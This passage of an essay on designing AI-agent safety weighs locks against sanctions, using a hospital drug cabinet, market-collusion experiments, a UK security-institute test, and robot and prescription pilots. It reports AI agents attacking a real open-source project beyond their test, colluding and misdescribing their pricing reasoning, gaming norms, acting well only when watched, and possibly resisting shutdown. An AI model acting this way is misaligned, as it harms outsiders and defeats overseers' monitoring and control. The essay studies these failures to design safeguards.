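The small DeepSeek model also responded to a norm without achieving its purpose. When the instructions told the agents to avoid collusion, the average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90, even though the collusive profit measure fell from 0.442 to 0.188, which alone would suggest partial compliance. The agents had set prices so badly that firms earned less and customers paid more. The same kind of instruction worked better with GPT-5.4, so written prohibitions failed in these experiments partly because of the particular models used.

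When a more capable model misbehaves, it can be unclear whether it knew that it was breaking a norm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) concerns a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. The institute gave agents hacking exercises with access to the open internet and some safety filters turned off. Its technical report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, counts 19 cases of unauthorised action on the live internet across 122 attempts. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to attack the exercise through an open-source project run by real people. Its attacks failed, and the institute knows of no harm.

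According to the technical report, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute had not instructed the models to stay off the internet. The incident therefore does not establish that the model knowingly broke a norm.

The uncertainty matters for deterrence, because a sanction can deter an agent only if the agent recognises when it applies. A cabinet agent that mistook a live ward for an exercise might open the drawer however large the penalty for breaking N1.

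The opposite problem is an agent that behaves well only because it suspects someone is watching. AISI could not rule this out in its tests of whether models sabotage safety research. Deterrence requires this sensitivity to monitoring, but such an agent will break norms wherever it believes nobody is watching.

### One scheme for very different models

Models differ in how well they follow the same rule, as they did with the written prohibition in the Cournot market. Large differences would make it hard to design one sanction scheme for all models.

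Suppose, for illustration, that one model cheats on its tasks in 1% of runs and another in 60%, and that a client applies the same scheme to both. As in the earlier cabinet example, the client's monitor catches a fifth of violations and raises a false alarm in a twentieth of honest runs. For 1,000 runs of each model, this gives:

| | Model that cheats in 1% of runs | Model that cheats in 60% of runs |
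|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating | 10 | 600 |
| Cheating caught | 2 | 120 |
| False alarms | about 50 | 20 |

About 96% of the sanctions on the model that rarely cheats would punish honest work, compared with 14% of those on the model that cheats frequently. The client could require a second check before it sanctions a model that rarely cheats, but the same requirement would let a model that cheats frequently avoid more sanctions. For a model that cheats in most runs, withholding the task makes more sense than working out the right fine.

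The scheme also has to track violations by model rather than by company. A supplier can replace the model behind an agent overnight. The agent's record then describes software that is no longer running, and the new model starts with no record, even if it often violates norms.

A model's cheating rate also doesn't measure how it responds to penalties. A single fine might stop a model that cheats often, yet fines might have no effect on one that rarely cheats. To set sanctions for a model, a designer would need to test it with and without them, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did.

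### Violations that monitors find late or miss

In AISI's test, the unauthorised activity ran from 25 to 28 July, and the institute's security team noticed it on the last day. Unusual network traffic, including a connection through the anonymity network Tor, alerted the team, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. An agent that used only ordinary websites might have gone unnoticed for longer.

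Developers can also search their records afterwards. After four similar incidents in tests run for the company, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Such a search is thorough, but it comes too late for a runtime sanction because the run that broke the norm has ended. Any penalty now falls on a different run of the same model, which may have no information about the violation. A late discovery can still support a claim against the principal. The evaluation organisation METR reported in October 2026 that monitoring inside laboratories also has gaps.

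Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor could read that reasoning for evidence of a violation. This works poorly for collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports a test that adjusted a model's internal activations to make it more or less collusive. The model's collusive profit ranged from 0.013, almost perfect competition, to 0.781. Across that range, another language model that read the reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at between 32% and 34%. Six other models used as judges did no better.

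Such direct adjustment is artificial, and it may separate reasoning from behaviour more than ordinary training does. But *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from nine language models rather than one altered model. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intentions accurately but misrepresented how it set its prices. The model whose reasoning best matched its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level. Lee and Park conclude that reading the reasoning cannot be the only safeguard. The program in the Cournot experiment avoided this problem by checking only what firms produced, which works when the violation shows up in public data.

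### Norm avoidance

An agent can also learn to avoid the conditions under which a norm applies while still doing what the norm was meant to prevent. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, where an agent finds a way to score well without doing what its designer intended. The taxi that escaped the speed limit by waiting until it was late is an example. A monitor that checks the speed limit and its exception would report no violation, so neither better detection nor a larger fine would help.

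Alcaraz tests several remedies on reinforcement learning agents in different environments. In some, the agent itself brings about the exception that switches off the norm, while in others something outside its control does. Some environments also offer a route to the goal that complies fully with the norm. These differences matter because a monitor that checks only the current state cannot distinguish a taxi delayed by traffic from one that waited on purpose, since both are late. It also needs information about how the taxi came to be late and what else it could have done.

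A sanction scheme creates similar opportunities when it relies on thresholds. In the Cournot experiment, a firm could get relief from its penalties only if market concentration, the sum of the squared market shares, was 0.65 or lower. With two firms, one could meet this condition while holding 77% of a product's market, compared with 64% under competition. On the researchers' scale, this counts as moderate collusion. The program also refused 244 suspension requests because the firm had not coordinated for enough rounds in a row, so a firm could in principle avoid suspension by competing occasionally. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not report that any agent deliberately exploited these rules, but they list such loopholes among those future tests should look for.

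More capable agents are likely to find more ways to evade detection and sanctions. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, argues that agents which compete hard will treat institutions as obstacles to get around, so designers should build sanctions to withstand deliberate evasion from the start. Blocking forbidden acts does not depend on the agent's motives. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, found that a simulated settlement kept blocking invalid acts after they replaced its inhabitants' decision-making with a language model, but they did not test agents that were trying to get around the block.

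### Sanctions that do not deter

A defender of regulation can reply that sanctions can compensate for harm as well as deter it. Even if the cabinet agent never responds to fines, a payment from its supplier can still cover the cost of tracing a missing opioid and treating anyone who took it. Unlike deterrence, compensation does not depend on what the agent expects, only on whether the hospital can prove the loss and collect the money.

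Sanctions also settle who answers for a violation, which is not obvious when an agent acts without instructions. The Record, a news site, reports that the 2026 incidents raised questions about liability. In AISI's test, for example, one organisation built the model, and another gave it internet access and turned off some of its filters. If the attack on the open-source project had succeeded, its maintainers would have needed to know which organisation to approach. A hospital can settle this in advance with a contract that makes the supplier responsible for unauthorised releases and the hospital responsible for faults in its own records.

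Finally, the hospital can use sanctions to find out which norms and penalties need changing. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* describes a process with separate roles. A detector notices regulated acts, an evaluator decides whether each one deserves a sanction, and an executor imposes it. A controller then checks whether the sanctioned behaviour changes, and a legislator uses the record to revise the norms and sanctions. If fines did not change the cabinet agent's behaviour, the controller would notice, and the legislator could replace the fine with a lock.

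This reply is sound, but it gives the hospital a different reason for sanctions. The hospital would then judge them by how quickly the supplier repaired the harm and whether the rules improved, rather than by how rarely violations occurred. All of these purposes still depend on detection, since nobody can claim compensation for a release that nobody noticed. Money also does not repair every harm, so the reply is much stronger for a missing ampoule than for a fatal dose.

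## Dividing AI safety requirements between the two designs

A third position is that a system should use both designs, and its designer should assign each norm to one of them. The hospital, for example, could lock away lethal amounts of morphine and keep ordinary doses in a cabinet drawer that the agent can open while a monitor watches.

### The case for a mixed system

Noriega and colleagues include the mixture in their general model of a regulated system. Software makes some constraints unbreakable, breaking some norms always brings a sanction, and enforcers may decide whether to sanction violations of others. Noriega and colleagues expect the balance to depend on practical matters such as efficiency, risk and liability. One of their examples is hospital management, where the system hard-wires many rules but may leave others breakable.

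The best argument for mixing is that the main objections to each design apply to different norms. Locks do badly when an emergency justifies a violation, and sanctions do badly when nobody can repair the harm. N1 attracts both objections, but the hospital can split it and then treat N2 and N3 separately:

- The cabinet never releases a fatal dose. A lock enforces this without exceptions.
- The agent releases no ordinary dose without authorisation. It can break this norm, and a person reviews each violation.
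- The agent meets emergency requests within ten minutes. The hospital charges the supplier for delays that the agent could have avoided.
- The pharmacist learns of every unauthorised release. The cabinet's software sends the message itself.

Unlike a fully locked or fully open cabinet, a partly locked one lets the patient in pain get morphine without a signature and also prevents any patient from getting a fatal dose.

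### Drawing the line

The weak point of the mixed position is that someone must decide which norms to lock, and the decision can be wrong. Suppose that in every 1,000 requests there are j emergencies in which the agent ought to break N1, and a lock does harm b each time it prevents this. Without the lock, the agent would make u improper releases, each doing harm h. The lock is better if

u·h > j·b

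With u = 2, h = 30, j = 1 and b = 50, the lock prevents harm of 60 and causes harm of 50. If there are actually two such emergencies in every 1,000 requests, the lock causes harm of 100, so the hospital should have left the drawer unlocked.

Locking too much is also the harder mistake to discover. Ghoroghi points out that people can measure the results of a permitted command but have no record of what a refused one would have done. Ghoroghi suggests replaying refused commands on a more accurate model and studying permitted commands that came close to the limit. The hospital could similarly have a doctor compare each refusal with the patient's notes the next day.

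The people who decide which requirements to enforce by prevention may have an interest in the outcome. A supplier that earns money from each request will want fewer of these locks, and patients have no part in the decision. Ghoroghi proposes making some rules harder to change than others. The parties to an agreement can relax an ordinary rule by recording their consent. To change an entrenched rule, they need advance notice, the consent of every class of party and a human signature. A rule should be entrenched if the worst harm to outsiders from an easy change exceeds the worst harm from delay and rigidity. This protects outsiders from hasty changes, but it also makes a badly placed lock harder to remove.

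### Between a lock and a log

A designer can sometimes avoid the choice by letting an agent act and undoing the act if the result is bad. Grossi and colleagues call this a retarded precondition, because the system checks the condition only after the action. In their dice example, an ordinary lock would have to forbid every throw, while this method cancels only the sixes. The check can also come much later. In another example, a country applies the tax consequences of leaving to people who move abroad, but withdraws them if it finds after three years that those people have come back.

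Correcting a violation afterwards works only if some action can restore the earlier state and nobody has yet relied on the result. A tax authority can bill someone for three years of unpaid tax, but a company can't make a password secret again after its agent has published it. Irreversible acts like this have to be checked before they happen. A designer can sometimes allow time for the check by adding a delay, for example by holding an outgoing email for a minute before the server sends it.

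An emergency override blocks an action by default but lets someone bypass the block. Many hospitals have one in their patient record systems, known as "break-the-glass" after the pane over a fire alarm. A nurse without permission to see a record can open it by declaring an emergency and giving a reason. The software logs the nurse's name, and somebody reviews the access afterwards.

A similar override on the cabinet would restore the arrow that the lock removed, so it would be possible to violate N1 again. The lock would now enforce a weaker norm, that nobody opens the drawer without authorisation unless they leave a name and a reason. The software would detect every use of the override, but a person would still have to judge whether the emergency was real. If staff used it forty times a day and the reviewer had time to check ten, an improper use would have a one-in-four chance of being found.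 An attacker could plant text that persuades the cabinet agent that there is an emergency, so it is safer to give the override to a nurse, though one would then have to be nearby.

The lightest of these techniques leaves the norm breakable and regiments only the record. The drawer opens whenever the agent asks, but only after the software has written an entry in the log:

□(release → logged)

A monitor can enforce this by blocking the release, even though it does not stop the agent from breaking N1. Kaul and colleagues assume that their signed receipts go into a ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed. This assumption is very important because an agent that could secretly edit the ledger could hide its violations.

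### Five tests for a requirement

Five questions help a designer to place a requirement:

- Does the system control the act?
- Can anyone undo the harm?
- Can the designer list the exceptions in advance?
- Would somebody notice a violation in time to limit the damage?
- Would a sanction change the behaviour of the agent or its owner?

The designer can lock an act only if the system controls it. A lock is best when the harm would be permanent and the exceptions can be listed in advance. If the harm would be permanent but the exceptions are unpredictable, as with morphine, it is better to let a human override the lock. Undoing the act is enough when somebody would notice the problem in time. Sanctions suit the remaining norms, provided that someone responds to them.

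Neither regimentation nor regulation makes an agent safe if it could do permanent harm that nobody can control, notice or deter. The owner should remove the access that makes the harm possible or not use the agent.

The table applies the tests to four common requirements for AI agents.

| | Spending limit | No improper deletion of data | Honesty towards users | Compliance with shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
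| System controls the act | Yes, for payments it processes | Yes, in its own storage | Only whether a message goes out | Yes, on the operator's machines |
| Harm can be undone | Sometimes | Only if a copy remains | Only until the user relies on it | Perhaps not |
| Exceptions can be listed | Yes | Mostly | No | Mostly |
| Violation noticed in time | Yes | If someone misses the data soon enough | Often not | Yes, unless the agent hides |
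| Sanction changes behaviour | Possibly | Possibly | Mainly through the company | Unlikely |
| Suitable design | Lock | Undo period, then a lock on final erasure | Sanctions and training | Lock outside the agent's reach |

A spending limit is the easiest of the four. If an agent has already spent S today, the limit is L and it asks to pay x, the software allows the payment only if

S + x ≤ L

The limit must cover the day's total, or the agent could split a large purchase into small ones. The software must also set the money aside as soon as it approves a payment. Suppose two agents share a limit of £500, of which they have spent £400, and each asks to pay £80. If the software checks both requests before it records either, it will approve both and the agents will spend £560. The limit doesn't prevent unwise payments below it. Kaul and colleagues give the example of an agent permitted to issue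 refunds up to a certain sum. A particular refund may still need a manager's approval or the customer's consent, and their system can send such cases for review.

Deletion is much less dangerous if "delete" only hides the data for a time, because people can restore what they miss. The agent can then delete freely, and the designer only has to block it from erasing data permanently. The undo period may need to be long. If the agent deletes a file that the accountants open once a year, a thirty-day period will usually expire before anyone notices. But a long period can conflict with a duty to erase personal data, so the designer has to list that exception.

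Honesty does badly on most of the tests. Software can block a message but has no general way of checking whether it is true, and the recipient often can't tell when an answer is false. A designer can enforce a few substitutes in software, such as a rule that any price the agent quotes must match the catalogue, but has to rely on training, spot checks and pressure on the company for the rest. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a 2025 Utah law requires disclosure when generative AI is used in a consumer transaction and confirms liability for consumer protection violations that involve AI. The disclosure is easy to build into the software, and the liability gives the company a reason to care about everything else the agent tells its customers.

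Shutdown, like N2, requires the agent to do something by a deadline. A monitor usually can't enforce such a norm by blocking actions, but it can shut the agent down itself by cutting off the agent's computing power and access. Sanctions are a poor alternative because the most severe penalty for a software agent is usually removal, which is unlikely to deter an agent that is already resisting removal. Cutting off the agent works only while it runs on machines that the operator controls, so the operator also has to prevent it from copying itself elsewhere or changing the off switch. The main exceptions are agents that are dangerous to stop abruptly, such as a robot holding a heavy load, which need to reach a safe state first.

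### Buildings

Ghoroghi applies the mixed position to an office building in a worked example. On a summer afternoon, the building receives a request from the electricity grid to cut its power use by 120 kW, and the building operator's agent proposes letting the rooms warm up. An entrenched rule caps occupied rooms at 28 degrees. The verifier predicts a peak of 27.5 degrees, but its predictions may be wrong by 1.2 degrees, so it blocks the plan because the rooms could reach 28.7. The agent then proposes cooling the building beforehand and letting it warm up less, with a predicted peak of 26.7 degrees. Even with the full error, the rooms would reach at most 27.9 degrees, so the verifier accepts this plan, 47 seconds after the grid's request.

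Ghoroghi uses regimentation for the temperature cap, the equipment limits and the limit on peak power, because breaches immediately harm people who can't renegotiate, and the verifier can check these limits in time. Carbon emissions are regulated instead, because a single event emits little and forecasts of the grid's emissions are too uncertain. The system checks metered emissions against each agent's budget afterwards, and an agent that keeps exceeding its budget loses reputation and may eventually be excluded.

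This design exists only on paper, and Ghoroghi warns that errors in real buildings are commonly larger than 1.2 degrees. With an error of 2 degrees, the second plan could also reach 28.7 degrees, and the verifier would have to block it. Blocking plans based on a poor model is safe for the occupants but leaves the building with little to offer the grid.

### Robots

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a mixed design on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base. A gate checks each action before it starts, which they describe as regimentation. A watcher then monitors the movement, and a recovery component can retry the action, reverse it or hand over to a person. They compared this design with no checks, filters that only check beforehand, and safety checks inside each of the robot's skills.

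| | Unauthorised actions blocked | Violations detected during movement | Unsafe continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Strong filters beforehand | 96.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% |
| Gate, watcher and recovery | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% |

The gate blocked no more than the strong filters did. The difference came from the watcher, because a movement that was permissible at the start can become dangerous when someone walks into the room.

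The detection rate mostly reflects the researchers' own choices. They gave the watcher a 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% chance of noticing a violation, depending on the setting, for an average of 60%. The experiment therefore shows what a watcher adds if it works that well, but gives no evidence that real watchers do. In this simulation, the watcher noticed only about a quarter of the occasions when a person came too close, because it was designed to look for people only in the setting meant for shared spaces.

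Qin and colleagues prove that no action can bypass the gate, but 17 of 507 unauthorised actions still got through it because its rules didn't cover every context. Attempts to reverse actions succeeded only 53.3% of the time, partly because some actions have no earlier state to return to, and reversal sometimes fails even when there is one.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing a similar division on patients. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state allowed the company Nolla Health to use an AI system to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review.

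The list of treatments is a form of regimentation. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that, according to Nolla, the system can select only from treatments approved in advance. The state limits the system to low-risk creams and gels and excludes all oral drugs. The software must also block or refer certain patients, including minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne.

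Choosing the right cream for a patient takes judgment, and the design for this requirement changes as evidence builds up. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. Finally, physicians review only a sample. The norm stays the same, but the design moves from preventing violations to detecting them afterwards. The published details differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician in the first stage and daily reviews in the second, while the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires two physicians and then weekly reviews. To move on from the first stage, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss none of the cases it should have blocked. A serious failure returns it to full review.

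The state is less willing to test a use the more harm a wrong answer would do and the harder it would be to undo, a rule that resembles the second of the five tests. The state also puts pressure on people and firms that can respond to it. A licensed physician's name is on every prescription, the company must carry malpractice insurance or cover claims itself, and the state can end the agreement at any time. The agreements are also meant to prevent a company from gaining by referring fewer cases to a physician.

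The line was contested in an earlier pilot, in which Utah agreed in January 2026 to let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members and urged the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still approving every renewal. That answered the concern about the first phase, but not about the later phases, which had lighter review. The state has since removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from Doctronic's list. It also changed the condition for leaving the first phase from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 for each group of drugs. Under the old rule, a drug the system had rarely handled could have moved to lighter review because of the system's record with other drugs.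 The approval stage gave the state time to make these changes while physicians were still checking every renewal.

### What "hard constraint" means in Claude's constitution

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies mostly on explained principles and judgment. The Decoder reports that the constitution's only rigid rules are "hard constraints", worded as absolute prohibitions. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that one bans help with biological weapons. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) mentions another, that Claude must not "kill or disempower" humanity.

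In planning and optimisation, a hard constraint removes any action that would break it from the program's options. Azar reports that Anthropic uses Claude's constitution in training, to generate example data and to rank Claude's responses. Unlike a hard constraint, this training makes a forbidden response less likely but leaves the transition to the violation state in the graph.

The phrase therefore covers two separate properties, which can occur in any combination.

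| | Agent can break the norm | Agent cannot break the norm |
|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | Claude's ban on helping with biological weapons | A lock that never releases a fatal dose |
| Exceptions possible | N2, if the hospital excuses some delays | A spending limit that a manager can raise |

The absolute wording is still useful because a model that has learned a flat prohibition may be harder to argue into an exception than one that weighs each request on its merits. Both of the reported rules also prohibit only Claude's own conduct, so Claude can satisfy both by refusing, unlike the cabinet agent, which cannot satisfy both N1 and N2.

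But a small chance of failure adds up over many attempts. If training reduces the chance of a forbidden answer to one in a million, the model would still give about ten such answers over ten million attempts by people looking for a weakness. That would be an excellent result for a rule about swearing, but even one answer may be too many for a rule about biological weapons.

By the five tests, this ban calls for regimentation. The harm could be permanent, the exceptions are few, the developer might never learn of a violation, and a sanction on the model would come too late. Anthropic runs Claude on servers where it can check inputs and outputs, so it can add a filter that stops dangerous answers even if the model produces them. The filter has to recognise a dangerous answer, so it has the same problem as the speed camera. It will turn away people who work on vaccines if it is strict, and let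 some answers about weapons through if it is lenient.
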